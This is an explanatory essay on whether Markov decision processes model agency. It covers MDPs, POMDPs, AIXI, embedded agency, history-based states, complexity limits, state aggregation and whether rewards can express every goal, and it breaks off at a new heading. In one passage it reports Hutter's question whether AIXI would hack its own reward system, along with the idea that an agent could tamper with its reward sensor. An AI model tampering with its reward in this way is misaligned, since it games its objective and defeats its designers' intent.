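# Do Markov decision processes capture agency? What the standard model of agents leaves out, and the formal alternatives

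## What is a Markov decision process, and what does it assume about the agent?

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of making a series of decisions whose results depend partly on chance. At each step, the world is in some state. The decision maker picks an action and receives a numerical reward, and the world moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action. Operations researchers developed the model in the 1950s, and one early application was deciding who should receive the Sears mail-order catalogue. Ecologists, economists and telecommunications engineers use it today, but it is used most in reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns to act by trial and error from rewards. Reinforcement learning calls the decision maker the *agent* and everything the agent deals with the *environment*.

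MDPs work very well for finding good decisions, which is what people built them for, but that doesn't show that they also describe what an agent is. People, animals and robots differ from the model's decision maker in obvious ways. They are part of the world they act on, and that world can damage or change them. Others can predict what they will do. They have to think with a brain or a computer that is much smaller than the world and takes time to reach an answer.

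### The five parts, and a robot with a battery

Written out, an MDP is a list of five things, $(S, A, P, R, \gamma)$, which is the form that *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) uses:

- $S$, the set of states the world can be in;
- $A$, the set of actions the agent can take;
- $P(s' \mid s, a)$, the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$;
- $R(s, a)$, the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$;
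- $\gamma$, the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much a reward one step later counts compared with the same reward now.

Some definitions add to this list or drop items from it. For example, *Real-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Ramstedt and Pal, 2019) adds a probability for each starting state and leaves out the discount. The process is called "Markov" because the probabilities in $P$ depend only on the current state and action, regardless of how the world reached that state.

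A *policy* $\pi$ is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. The *value* of a state under a policy is the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it starts there and follows the policy:

$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots \mid s_0 = s\right]$$

Nobody has to add up this infinite sum directly. Everything after the first reward is just the value of the next state, discounted once, so values obey a recursion named after the mathematician Richard Bellman. For the best possible policy, the Bellman equation is

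$$V^*(s) = \max_a \left[ R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\, V^*(s') \right]$$

Take a robot with two states, charged and flat, and a discount of 0.9. A charged robot that works earns 2 and goes flat with probability 0.5. A flat robot recharges, which earns 0 and always succeeds. The two values then satisfy

$$V(\text{charged}) = 2 + 0.9\,[\,0.5\,V(\text{charged}) + 0.5\,V(\text{flat})\,]$$

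$$V(\text{flat}) = 0 + 0.9\,V(\text{charged})$$

Substituting the second line into the first gives $V(\text{charged}) = 2 + 0.855\,V(\text{charged})$, so the charged state is worth $2/0.145 \approx 13.8$ and the flat state about 12.4. The flat state is worth nearly as much because it is only one step from the charged state.

So far the robot has had no choice of action. Suppose it can also idle when charged, which earns 1 and keeps the battery full. Idling once and then working is worth $1 + 0.9 \times 13.8 \approx 13.4$, less than the 13.8 for working, so the best policy is to work. If idling earned 1.4, idling forever would be worth 14, and the best policy would be to idle.

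Larger problems need a computer, which can start with a guess of 0 for every value, put the guesses into the right-hand side of the Bellman equation to get new ones, and repeat. In the original problem, without idling, the guesses for charged and flat go from 0 and 0 to 2 and 0, then 2.9 and 1.8, then about 4.1 and 2.6. Each round cuts the largest error by at least a tenth, so the guesses converge on the true values.

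### Dropping the assumptions about the environment

*Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025), a dissertation, lists the key assumptions of a Markov decision process as full observability (the agent sees the whole state), the Markov property, and stationarity (the transition and reward functions stay the same over time). These are mostly assumptions about the environment, and researchers have found ways to do without each of them.

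A *partially observable* MDP, or POMDP, drops the assumption that the agent can observe the full state. It adds a set of observations and a probability for each observation given the state. Suppose the robot has no battery gauge, only a warning lamp that lights 80% of the time when the battery is flat and 10% of the time when it is charged. After one spell of work from a full charge, the battery has a 50% chance of being flat. If the lamp then comes on, Bayes' rule raises that probability to $0.40/(0.40+0.05)$, or about 89%. A single observation no longer gives the agent all the information it needs, so its policy has to depend on the *history*, the sequence of actions, observations and rewards so far.

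One can also drop the hidden state. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, start from a finite set of actions and a finite set of observations, which together they call the interface. The environment is then any function that takes a history ending in an action and returns probabilities for the next observation. The agent is any function that takes a history ending in an observation and returns probabilities for the next action. The two take turns, perhaps forever. Neither function has to be Markov or stationary. Bowling and Elelimy had the same aim in *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025), where they wrote that ideally the only constraints would be on the interface, not on how the environment behaves.

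### AIXI

The best-known agent for this general setting is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI does not know which environment it is in. It treats as possible every environment that a computer program could produce, gives shorter programs more weight, and picks the action with the highest expected reward under that mixture. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter's own exposition, presents this as the Bellman equations with one change, which is that a universal distribution over environments replaces the true one.

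Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the agent's choice at step $k$ of a life of $m$ steps in one line. It is easier to follow in two, with $e_t$ for the observation and reward of step $t$ taken together, and $1{:}m$ for "steps 1 to $m$":

$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{e_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{e_m} \Big( \sum_{t=k}^{m} r_t \Big)\, \xi(e_{1:m} \mid a_{1:m})$$

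$$\xi(e_{1:m} \mid a_{1:m}) = \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_{1:m})\,=\,e_{1:m}} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The second line defines $\xi$, the weight AIXI gives to a whole course of events, and is the place to start.

- $q$ is a program that could be the environment, and $U$ is a universal computer that runs it. Fed the actions $a_1$ to $a_m$, the program prints observations and rewards. The sum keeps only the programs whose output matches everything AIXI has seen so far, plus one imagined future.
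- $2^{-\ell(q)}$ is the weight of program $q$, where $\ell(q)$ is its length in bits. Each extra bit halves the weight.
- $\sum_{t=k}^{m} r_t$, in the first line, is the total reward from now to the end of life in that imagined future. There is no discount in this version because the life is finite.
- The alternating $\max$ and $\sum$ signs before it are the planning. AIXI averages over what the environment might send back and maximises over its own actions, in the order in which they would happen, much as a chess program alternates between its own moves and its opponent's.

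AIXI learns by eliminating programs that don't match what it has observed. Suppose it has pulled a lever three times and received a reward of 1 each time, and only two programs still fit: a 10-bit program in which the lever always gives the reward, and a 12-bit program in which it gives the reward three times and then stops. The shorter program has four times the weight, so AIXI assigns an 80% probability to a fourth reward. If that reward doesn't come, AIXI permanently rules out the 10-bit program.

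Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) explain in *From AGI to ASI* that no other agent gets a higher expected reward than AIXI, averaged over all computable environments with these weights, though AIXI does not get the highest reward in every single environment. Nobody can run AIXI, because its choice is only computable in the limit, meaning that a program can produce better and better guesses but can never tell when it has reached the right one. Scaled-down versions can be run, and Hutter describes one that learned tic-tac-toe, Pac-Man and a simple form of poker without knowing the rules.

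AIXI drops nearly every restriction that the MDP places on the environment, but the agent is still outside the environment, sending in actions and receiving observations and rewards. The separation is even sharper than in the MDP, because AIXI considers only computable environments and is not itself computable, so none of those environments can contain it.

### Alexei and Emmy

In *Embedded Agents*, the opening part of a series for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Demski and Garrabrant compare two characters to show what this separation leaves out. The first, Alexei, is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, and he can hold in his head the entire game and every other game he might be playing. He never has to think about himself, because he is not in the game. Demski and Garrabrant call agents like him *dualistic*,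 and their formal example is AIXI.

Emmy is playing real life. She is an *embedded* agent, one that is part of the environment she acts on, and they list four features of such agents:

- they have no well-defined input and output channels;
- they are smaller than their environment;
- they can reason about themselves and improve themselves;
- they consist of the same kind of parts as the environment.

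Emmy cannot choose the way Alexei does. He has a function from button presses to results, and he picks the press with the best result. Emmy has no such function, because her action is itself a fact about the world that contains her. She will take only one action, so it is unclear what it means for that action to be better than the others. Learning is also harder for her. Alexei starts with a full set of possible games and crosses off those that do not match what he sees on the screen. Emmy cannot store even one complete and accurate description of her world, so ruling out hypotheses cannot leave her with the correct one.

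The four features depend on each other. Emmy can improve herself because she has parts. A world much bigger than she is may contain copies of her, and if a copy runs the same program on the same inputs, it is unclear where her output channel is and whether she controls one body or two.

This is a comparison, not a theorem, and Demski and Garrabrant admit that they use AIXI as "a bit of a foil". The longer paper version, *Embedded Agency* (2019), describes the work as an informal survey of obstacles. An engineer could fairly reply that every model simplifies and that many real problems are close enough to Alexei's, such as controlling a robot arm in a cage with a fixed set of motors and a camera. It therefore helps to state exactly which simplifications the loop makes, since a given problem may violate one and satisfy the rest.

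### What the loop takes for granted

The robot with the battery is enough to show all five.

- The channels are fixed. The set of actions and the set of observations are the same at every step. If the robot loses a wheel, the model can only record this as a state in which the command "drive" does nothing. The command itself is still there.
- The policy sits outside the state. $S$ describes the battery and leaves out the robot's program, so nothing that happens in the environment can rewrite that program. This leads to an oddity in the example: the flat robot "chooses" to recharge, although a real robot with a flat battery has no running computer to choose with.
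- Reward arrives intact. The environment works out $R(s,a)$ and the agent receives that exact number, with no sensor or wire in between that could fail or that the agent could tamper with. Hutter did raise this problem in 2012, when he asked whether AIXI would take "drugs", i.e. hack its own reward system. His guess was that it probably would not, because an early death would mean little reward in the long run, but he counted such questions as largely unexplored.
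- The environment responds only to actions. $P(s' \mid s, a)$ has a place for the action and none for the policy. Two robots with different programs face identical odds whenever they do the same thing in the same state. A thief who has read the robot's program, and so knows which door it would leave unguarded tonight, does not fit.
- Calculation is free and instant. The Bellman equation contains a maximum over all actions, AIXI's formula contains a search through its entire future, and neither charges anything for the work.

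Ramstedt and Pal studied the last of these directly. In the usual setup the environment pauses while the agent selects an action, and engineers often enforce this by freezing the simulator. They instead gave the agent exactly one time step to choose while the world kept moving. Soft Actor-Critic, which they considered the best continuous-control algorithm at the time, did worse under this rule on simulated control tasks. They then added the action already under way to the state, which turns the real-time problem back into an ordinary MDP. An algorithm they designed around that structure beat Soft Actor-Critic with and without the pause. This is progress on delay, but every decision still takes one step no matter how much computation goes into it, so the agent cannot consider whether a problem deserves more thought.

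### A model of the environment and none of the agent

Four of the five assumptions are at least partly about the agent (the exception is the one about what the environment responds to), and yet the dissertation's list of key assumptions mentions none of them. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, have an explanation for this sort of omission. They argue that the field suffers from an "environment spotlight", a habit of modelling environments and neglecting agents. (Another of their dogmas is the reward hypothesis, the claim that every goal amounts to maximising reward.)

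They find that reinforcement learning has a canonical mathematical model of an environment, the MDP or a close relative such as the POMDP, but no clear equivalent for an agent. Q-learning, a popular algorithm that keeps a running estimate of how good each action is in each state, is one way an agent might work, just as a particular maze is one environment, so it doesn't describe what agents have in common. They think the field's focus on environments is understandable. Every MDP has at least one optimal policy that is a fixed rule from states to actions, and dynamic programming, the repeated use of the Bellman equation shown above, can find it. With such good tools for solving environments, the field came to treat the agent as whatever produces the solution. As a result, they say, it struggles even to define the difference between "model-based" and "model-free" agents, let alone to study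 embedded ones.

The history-based loop does contain a model of the agent, namely a function from histories to actions, and Abel and his co-authors count this among the candidate definitions. I don't think it separates agents from other things, because swapping the set of actions with the set of observations turns every agent into an environment and every environment into an agent, as the 2025 paper on plasticity notes. The definition therefore fits the weather as well as it fits a cat.

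That paper also offers, as a speculation, a stricter test. A system is an agent if and only if its observations have some influence on its actions (its plasticity) and its actions have some influence on its later observations (its empowerment). This test excludes a clock that ignores all input but includes a thermostat, which some readers will accept. The bigger difficulty is that, by the paper's main result, the agent's plasticity equals the environment's empowerment and the agent's empowerment equals the environment's plasticity, so whenever the agent passes the test, the environment passes too.

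Other proposals add internal parts. Bowling and Elelimy split the agent into a set of policies and a learning rule that picks one of them based on the history. *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (2026) defines a *bounded* agent by its limited internal representation, its policy, and an input channel that determines which signals get through. Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, respond to the complaint that a theory of the agent is missing by looking for one in biology, in thermodynamic accounts of how life began. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan thought in 2024 that the proposals available then agreed on many points. That may well still be true, but these later proposals disagree about what parts an agent has.

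## Can every situation be turned into a Markov decision process?

The best defence of the MDP starts with the modeller, who decides what counts as a state. If the next step depends on something the state leaves out, such as what happened an hour ago, the modeller can add it. They can even add everything that has happened so far, which makes the process Markov however complicated the environment is.

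### The whole history as the state

Dong, Van Roy and Zhou (2021), in *Simple Agent, Complex Environment*, write this out. Let $\rho(o \mid h, a)$ be the environment's probability for observation $o$ after history $h$ and action $a$, and let every history be a state. Taking action $a$ in history $h$ and observing $o$ leads to the longer history $hao$, so

$$P(hao \mid h, a) = \rho(o \mid h, a)$$

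and every other transition has probability 0. This is Markov because the current state is the whole past, so there is nothing else for the next state to depend on. An environment that changes over time is no problem either. The length of the history gives the time, so a rule that switches at step 1,000 is just a fixed rule about histories.

The Bellman equation carries over with histories in place of states:

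$$V^*(h) = \max_a \sum_o \rho(o \mid h, a)\,\big[\, r(h,a,o) + \gamma V^*(hao) \,\big]$$

With histories as states, the Bellman equation has exactly one bounded solution if rewards are bounded and the discount factor is below 1, as in an ordinary MDP. Consider a lever that gives a reward of 1 for each of the first three pulls and 0 after that. If the state is only the last reward, the process is not Markov, because a 1 is sometimes followed by another 1 and sometimes by a 0. If the state is the full history, the state after three rewarded pulls is distinct from the earlier ones, and the next pull always gives 0.

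A modeller who knows the hidden structure of the problem can use the *belief*, a probability for each hidden state, as a shorter substitute for the history. Suppose that when the robot with the unreliable warning lamp works with a flat battery, it achieves nothing and the battery stays flat. The robot starts out certain that it is charged and works once. With probability 0.45 the lamp comes on and the robot's belief that the battery is flat becomes 89%, as before. With probability 0.55 the lamp stays off and the belief becomes 18%. The 0.45 and 0.55 are transition probabilities in an MDP whose states are beliefs, since the next belief depends only on the current one, the action and the lamp. If the robot works again from 18%, its belief becomes 92% or 24%, which adds two more states, and the number of states can keep growing without limit even though the battery has only two hidden states.

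Sometimes a short summary of the history keeps everything that matters. *Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs* (Hutter, 2014) gives several examples. In chess against an opponent whose strategy never changes, the current position is enough. Classical physics is roughly Markov if the state covers the last two moments, since two positions give a velocity. For a row of slot machines with fixed odds, a count of past results on each machine is enough.

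### What the conversion costs

An agent in an ordinary MDP learns by returning to the same state. If the robot works from a full charge a thousand times and the battery goes flat about five hundred times, the robot has a good estimate of the odds. If the state is the history, the agent visits each state at most once, because, in Hutter's words, "no history ever repeats". The same problem appears in the Bellman equation above, where the value of $h$ depends only on the values of longer histories, none of which the agent has seen.

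There are also far too many histories to list. With 4 actions and 10 observations, each step multiplies their number by 40, so ten steps give $40^{10}$, or about $10^{16}$. A computer checking a million histories per second would take over 300 years to check them all.

Planning can be hard even for an agent that knows exactly how its environment works. *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) shows that an ordinary MDP can be solved in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The partially observable version over a finite number of steps is PSPACE-complete, meaning that it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. Nobody has proved that PSPACE-complete problems need more than polynomial time, but almost everyone in the field expects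 that they do. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis also found that even after unlimited advance computation, an agent most likely could not carry out the optimal policy efficiently step by step.

Even approximately optimal policies for POMDPs can be hard to find. In *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk (2011) proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a history-dependent policy within a fixed fraction of the optimum for every POMDP, unless P = PSPACE (i.e. unless every problem in PSPACE can be solved in polynomial time). Converting a POMDP to an MDP doesn't remove the difficulty, because MDP algorithms are efficient relative to the number of states, and the conversion makes that number explode. A modeller can describe a huge MDP compactly, using rules instead of a full table, but they also proved that finding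 even an approximately optimal policy then takes more than polynomial time in the length of the description.

Without a limit on the number of steps, some of these questions are *undecidable*. No program can take an arbitrary POMDP and always determine correctly whether some policy has an expected total reward above a given level. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) explains the intuition: there are finitely many states but infinitely many probability distributions over them, so a search through plans may never be able to stop. It extends the claim to near-optimal policies under discounting, which looks too strong if "near-optimal" means within a fixed amount of the optimum. With a discount of 0.9 and rewards of at most 2, everything after step 100 adds less than 0.001 to the total, so a planner can ignore those later steps and solve the first 100 in a finite, though possibly extremely long,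 time.

These results all concern the worst case. Lusena and colleagues stress that existing algorithms are fast and close to optimal on many POMDPs, and they mention a well-known test maze that an agent can solve optimally with a single bit of memory. Settling for the best policy with a short description also helps. According to *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies*, finding such a policy belongs to a class that is probably easier than PSPACE, though still far beyond any problem with a known polynomial-time solution.

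The AI researcher Michael Cohen thinks that finite-state MDPs are not a very useful frame for general reinforcement learning, and his view fits these results well. He objects to the finite number of states, not to the Markov property, since he accepts the history argument. The world is not a finite-state Markov process that the agent can fully observe, and the construction that makes it fully observable also makes the state space infinite. Defenders of finite MDPs answer that theorems are much easier to prove in them, and that a simple setting can expose the core of a question that would be hard to see in a more general one. That is a good reason to use finite MDPs as toy models, but it doesn't show that the standard algorithms, which rely on a manageable set of recurring states, apply everywhere.

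### Grouping histories together

A more constructive reply is to group histories and treat each group as one state. Traditionally, the groups themselves had to form an MDP, so that the current group and action were enough to predict the next group. Hutter showed in 2014 that this requirement is stricter than necessary. The groups need not be Markov, as long as all the histories in a group have nearly the same optimal value for each action. Averaging over the histories in each group then gives a stand-in MDP whose best policy will be close to the best policy for the original problem.

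This leads to a surprising bound. Put two histories in the same group if the optimal values of all their actions agree after rounding to a grid. For rewards between 0 and 1 and a permitted loss of $\varepsilon'$, the number of states is then at most

$$\left(\frac{3}{\varepsilon'(1-\gamma)^3}\right)^{|A|}$$

where $|A|$ is the number of actions. With a discount of 0.9 the total reward can be at most 10. If we allow a loss of 1 and have two actions, 9 million states are enough. That is a lot for two actions, but the bound is the same for every environment, whether the observations come from a lamp or a video camera.

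However, the grouping depends on the optimal values, which the agent was trying to find. Hutter raises this problem himself and suggests that a learning algorithm could start from a large collection of possible groupings and favour those that represent the values well, without having to check whether the result is Markov. He sketches such an algorithm but leaves much of it for later work.

Cruder groupings can make the wrong action look better. Hutter gives an example with two states and two actions, for an agent that cares only about its next reward. Action $\alpha$ gives a reward of 1/6 in state 0 and 1 in state 1, and always leads to state 0. Action $\beta$ gives 0 in state 0 and 1/2 in state 1, and leads to either state with equal probability. The agent should therefore choose $\alpha$ in both states. But an agent that always plays $\alpha$ stays in state 0 and receives 1/6 per step,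 while one that always plays $\beta$ spends half its time in state 1 and receives 1/4 on average. If the two states are merged, $\beta$ therefore looks better, even though it is worse in each of them.

Dong and colleagues take the grouping as given and ask how well an agent can learn with it. Their agent has a limited memory, the *agent state*, which it updates using its previous value and the latest action and observation. The agent runs a form of Q-learning on agent states, with a bonus for actions it has rarely tried and a planning horizon that grows over time. They define the *distortion* as the largest difference in the optimal value of an action between histories that lead to the same agent state. Their main result is that the agent's long-run average reward falls short of the optimum by at most four times the distortion. In some environments, no policy based on those agent states can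 reduce the shortfall below the distortion, so the agent is within a factor of four of the best possible guarantee. The time to reach this level depends on the number of agent states and actions and on how long it takes to assess the best policy based on agent states, but not on the complexity of the environment.

They illustrate the agent with a service station that holds one customer at a time. Each customer pays \$1 on arrival. Slow service is free and finishes with probability 1/2 at each step, while fast service costs \$0.50 per step and always finishes in one step. The number of new customers depends on the longest service time among the last dozen customers, because long waits damage the station's reputation. Always serving fast earns the maximum of \$0.50 per step. The agent state is a single bit that records whether a customer is present, so it contains no information about reputation.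 Even so, in 200 simulations the Q-learning agent came to serve fast more often and raised its average reward. Two simpler agents never moved away from slow service. One assumed that the arrival rate was fixed. The other tested a small amount of fast service, which presumably achieved little because one slow customer in twelve is enough to spoil the reputation.

This answers the complaint that an agent can't learn in a world much bigger than itself, but the strength of the guarantee depends on the quality of the agent state. Rewards in this setting lie between 0 and 1 per step, so once the distortion reaches 0.25, the bound allows the agent to lose all the reward it could have earned. Distortion compares total rewards over a long horizon rather than single rewards, and an agent that forgets one important fact can easily pass that level. The designer also has to fix the rule for updating the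 agent state in advance. Dong and colleagues call this a limitation and point to MuZero, a game-playing program that learns its own update rule.

### The environment, the agent and the pair

In these proposals, "state" no longer means a condition of the world. It means whatever part of the past the agent needs to keep for some purpose, and a different purpose can require different states. Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026), in *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, separate three purposes that discussions of "world models" tend to mix together:

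- a model of the environment predicts observations for any actions the agent might take;
- a model of the agent predicts actions for any observations it might receive;
- a joint model predicts the actions and observations that will in fact occur when this agent meets this environment.

Each of the three models treats two histories as the same state if and only if they lead to identical predictions about everything that model covers. This makes each one the smallest exact model for its purpose, and the three can differ enormously in size.

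The environment in their example has one hidden bit. The action "reset" replaces the bit with a fair coin flip, and the action "hold" leaves it alone. After either action, the agent sees a reading of the bit that is wrong with a fixed probability below one half, say 20%.

After a reset and a reading of 1, the probability that the bit is 1 is 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. Each further hold with a reading of 1 multiplies the odds by four, so the probability rises to 94%, then 98.5%, then 99.6%, and so on without end. Each of these probabilities gives a slightly different forecast for the next reading after another hold. The environment model has to cover any series of actions, including a thousand holds in a row, so it needs infinitely many states.

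Now connect this environment to a simple controller with three modes, $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$. In $\alpha$ it resets and moves to $\beta$. In $\beta$ it holds, then moves to $\gamma$ if the reading is 1 and back to $\alpha$ if it is 0. In $\gamma$ it holds once more and returns to $\alpha$. The model of the agent needs only these three modes. The joint model needs five states, because the controller never holds more than twice before it resets:

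| Mode | Belief that the bit is 1 | Action | Chance of reading 1 | What comes next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\alpha$ | irrelevant, since a reset follows | reset | 50% | $\beta$, with belief 80% or 20% |
| $\beta$ | 80% | hold | 68% | $\gamma$ with belief 94% after a 1, otherwise $\alpha$ |
| $\beta$ | 20% | hold | 32% | $\gamma$ with belief 50% after a 1, otherwise $\alpha$ |
| $\gamma$ | 94% | hold | 76% | $\alpha$ |
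| $\gamma$ | 50% | hold | 50% | $\alpha$ |

An infinite environment and a three-state agent therefore combine into a joint model with five states. Baltieri and colleagues also define a restricted environment model, which covers only the actions the controller takes. It has the same five states plus a sixth, a dead end for all other actions. They prove that the joint model always determines this restricted model. It doesn't determine the full environment model, so someone who watched the controller forever could predict its readings perfectly but couldn't work out from the joint model alone what ten holds in a row would do.

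This example needs infinitely many states only if the states must summarize the history exactly. As a POMDP, the environment has just two hidden states. Beliefs above 99.6% give nearly the same forecasts, so we can pool them, and likewise those below 0.4%. Nine groups of histories are then enough to forecast the next reading after a hold to within a quarter of a percentage point, much as in Hutter's aggregation. But rounding doesn't remove the gap between "what would happen under any actions" and "what will happen".

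### Putting the agent into the state

So far the state has not included the agent. If the next state depends on the agent's program, it seems we can apply the conversion argument again and add the program to the state. For the robot with the battery, the state becomes a pair, such as (charged, always work when charged).

The action is now a consequence of the state. If the program $\pi$ picks actions with probabilities $\pi(a \mid s)$, then

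$$P_\pi(s' \mid s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s, a)$$

and the action has dropped out. What remains is a *Markov chain*, a process that moves from state to state with fixed probabilities and has no place for a decision. As Baltieri and colleagues note, this is the familiar result of fixing the policy in a fully observable MDP. From the robot's chain one can work out, for example, that in the long run it spends two thirds of its time charged and earns 4/3 per step. All of this is correct and useful, but the maximum in the Bellman equation now ranges over a single action, so there is nothing to optimise. A program that flips a coin changes only the probabilities.

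Whether everything "is" an MDP therefore depends on what we want from the model. One test is whether it gives the right probabilities for what will happen. Another is whether it can guide a choice, which takes predictions for actions that the agent may never take. A model can pass either test and fail the other. The Markov chain is a perfect description of the robot and offers no guidance. Hutter's stand-in MDP is the reverse, since its transition probabilities are in general not those of the real process, and yet its best policy is close to the best one available. The history-based MDP does pass both tests, at a price that no real agent can pay in full, as long as the agent stays outside and the environment responds only to what the agent has done. (The thief who has read the robot's program breaks that last condition.)

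A modeller can try to keep the choice by putting the program into the state while still leaving the action free. The model then needs a rule for what happens when the program in the state is "always work" and the action is "idle". The chain can't supply this rule, because that combination never occurs in it. Putting only some parts of the agent into the state, such as its wheels or battery, avoids the conflict but leaves the part that decides outside the state.

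The designer who installs the program can also make the choice. Suppose again that idling earns 1.4 per step. The designer can compare the state (charged, always work), which is worth 13.8, with (charged, always idle), which is worth 14, and install the second program. This is ordinary optimisation, with the designer outside the environment, where the agent used to be. A robot whose model of the world includes its own program has no such outside position, because its next action is already a fact in the model.

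## Can a reward signal express every goal?

The reward is the only part of an MDP that describes the agent's goal. In 2004, Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, proposed the *reward hypothesis*, which holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of the numerical rewards the agent receives. The computer scientist John McCarthy had defined intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. Bowling, Martin and colleagues point out in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2023) that if both men are right, solving reinforcement learning is enough to build AI.

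Whether a reward can express every goal depends heavily on what counts as a goal and when a reward captures one, and Sutton's wording leaves both open. Suppose a goal is a fixed rule from states to actions that somebody wants the agent to follow. A reward of 1 for each action that obeys the rule and 0 for any other expresses that goal, so the hypothesis is trivially true. But the designer has then already worked out what to do in every state, and the agent only has to follow the rule. It is more interesting to ask whether a reward can also rank all the behaviors that fall short of the ideal.

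### Five conditions on a goal

Bowling and colleagues treat a goal as a preference between histories or, since chance plays a part, between lotteries over histories. One policy is better than another if, from some time onwards, the lottery it produces is always the preferred one. A *Markov* reward depends only on the latest action and observation, and they let the discount factor vary with both. Their main theorem is that a Markov reward with such a discount factor can capture a preference if and only if the preference meets five conditions. The first four come from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern.

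- *Completeness*: for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. It can't regard them as incomparable. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel and colleagues doubt that a walk on the beach and a breakfast always have a common measure.
- *Transitivity*: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. A group can violate this even if each of its members is consistent, because majorities can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) shows why no reward can fit such pooled preferences: the three reward differences around the cycle must add up to zero, but all three would have to be positive.
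- *Independence*: someone who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin toss between an apple and chocolate to one between a banana and chocolate, whatever the coin's bias.
- *Continuity*: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. A robot that puts safety strictly above speed violates this. However small the chance of an accident, it won't accept that chance for a faster delivery.
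- *Temporal γ-indifference*: if the same experience $t$ comes before history A or history B, it multiplies the difference in their value by a factor $\gamma(t)$ between 0 and 1, which depends only on $t$.

Together, the first four conditions are equivalent to the existence of a *utility function* $u$, which gives each history a number such that the expected number ranks all lotteries. The fifth condition then reads

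$$u(tA) - u(tB) = \gamma(t)\,[\,u(A) - u(B)\,]$$

A Markov reward produces this relationship because it gives $u(th) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$, which has the same form as the Bellman equation. The $r(t)$ term cancels when we subtract the utilities of two histories that both begin with $t$. If $\gamma(t) = 1$, the agent doesn't care which of two equally likely histories is delayed until after $t$.

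Without the fifth condition, the hypothesis still holds in a weaker form. The reward for each step can be the resulting change in utility, $u(ht) - u(h)$, and these changes add up to the utility of the whole history. But this reward can depend on everything that has happened, so computing it may require remembering the entire history.

Psychologists have found that people often violate the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions. Bowling and colleagues reply that having a goal is different from pursuing it well, so irrational behaviour doesn't show that a person's goals are irrational. That seems right when the violations are mistakes, but it doesn't apply to someone who still considers two things incomparable after careful thought.

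### Watering a plant exactly once

Two years earlier, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, had taken the states of the environment as given and asked which tasks a Markov reward can express. They considered three kinds of task:

- a set of acceptable policies, with all others unacceptable;
- a ranking of policies, which may leave some pairs unranked;
- a ranking of trajectories, i.e. sequences of states and actions of a fixed length.

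For each of the three kinds, they found a task in some environment that no Markov reward expresses. One example with two states and two actions is enough to show this for all three. Its acceptable policies are those that take a different action in each state.

A robot passes a plant in the morning and again in the evening and should water it exactly once. The state is the time of day. The rewards for watering and skipping are $m_w$ and $m_s$ in the morning, and $e_w$ and $e_s$ in the evening.

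| Morning | Evening | Acceptable? | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| water | skip | yes | $m_w + \gamma e_s$ |
| skip | water | yes | $m_s + \gamma e_w$ |
| water | water | no | $m_w + \gamma e_w$ |
| skip | skip | no | $m_s + \gamma e_s$ |

The two acceptable totals add up to $m_w + m_s + \gamma(e_w + e_s)$, and so do the two unacceptable ones. Suppose a reward makes both acceptable policies optimal, with a total of $V$ each. The unacceptable totals then add up to $2V$, and neither can exceed $V$, so both equal $V$, which makes drowning the plant and neglecting it optimal too. Letting the acceptable policies differ in value doesn't help, because two numbers can't both be larger than two others with the same sum.

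The example doesn't depend on the day having only two steps. In an MDP, the best action in a state is the same however the agent got there. If both acceptable policies are optimal, then watering and skipping are both optimal in the morning and in the evening, so every combination is optimal. Abel and colleagues find that no choice of transition probabilities or discount factor makes the task expressible as a reward. The task violates temporal γ-indifference, one of the five conditions, under which an earlier event can shrink a preference but never reverse it. Here, whether skipping in the evening is better than watering depends on what happened in the morning.

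A real plant would have wet soil by the evening if the robot had already watered it, and the state can record this. If the state includes one extra bit for "watered today", the designer can give a reward of 1 in the evening if the robot has watered exactly once and 0 otherwise. So the impossibility depends on the choice of states, and adding history to the state, as in the previous section, removes it.

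Other tasks fail for the same reason, such as "keep moving in the same direction, whichever it is" on a grid where the state is only a position. These tasks are not rare either. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and in nearly every setting some of the sets were inexpressible. The more the acceptable policies differed from each other, the fewer sets a reward could express. (A few counterexamples are less convincing. One asks the agent to prefer one of two policies that differ only in a state neither ever reaches, and Bowling and colleagues reasonably reject this, since the two produce identical histories.)

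Abel and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm that a designer can use to check whether a reward can express a task. Given an environment and a task, it either returns a suitable reward or determines that none exists. The environment must be known, though, and even if a task has a suitable reward in each of several environments, there may be no single reward that works in all of them.

### Caution and competing objectives

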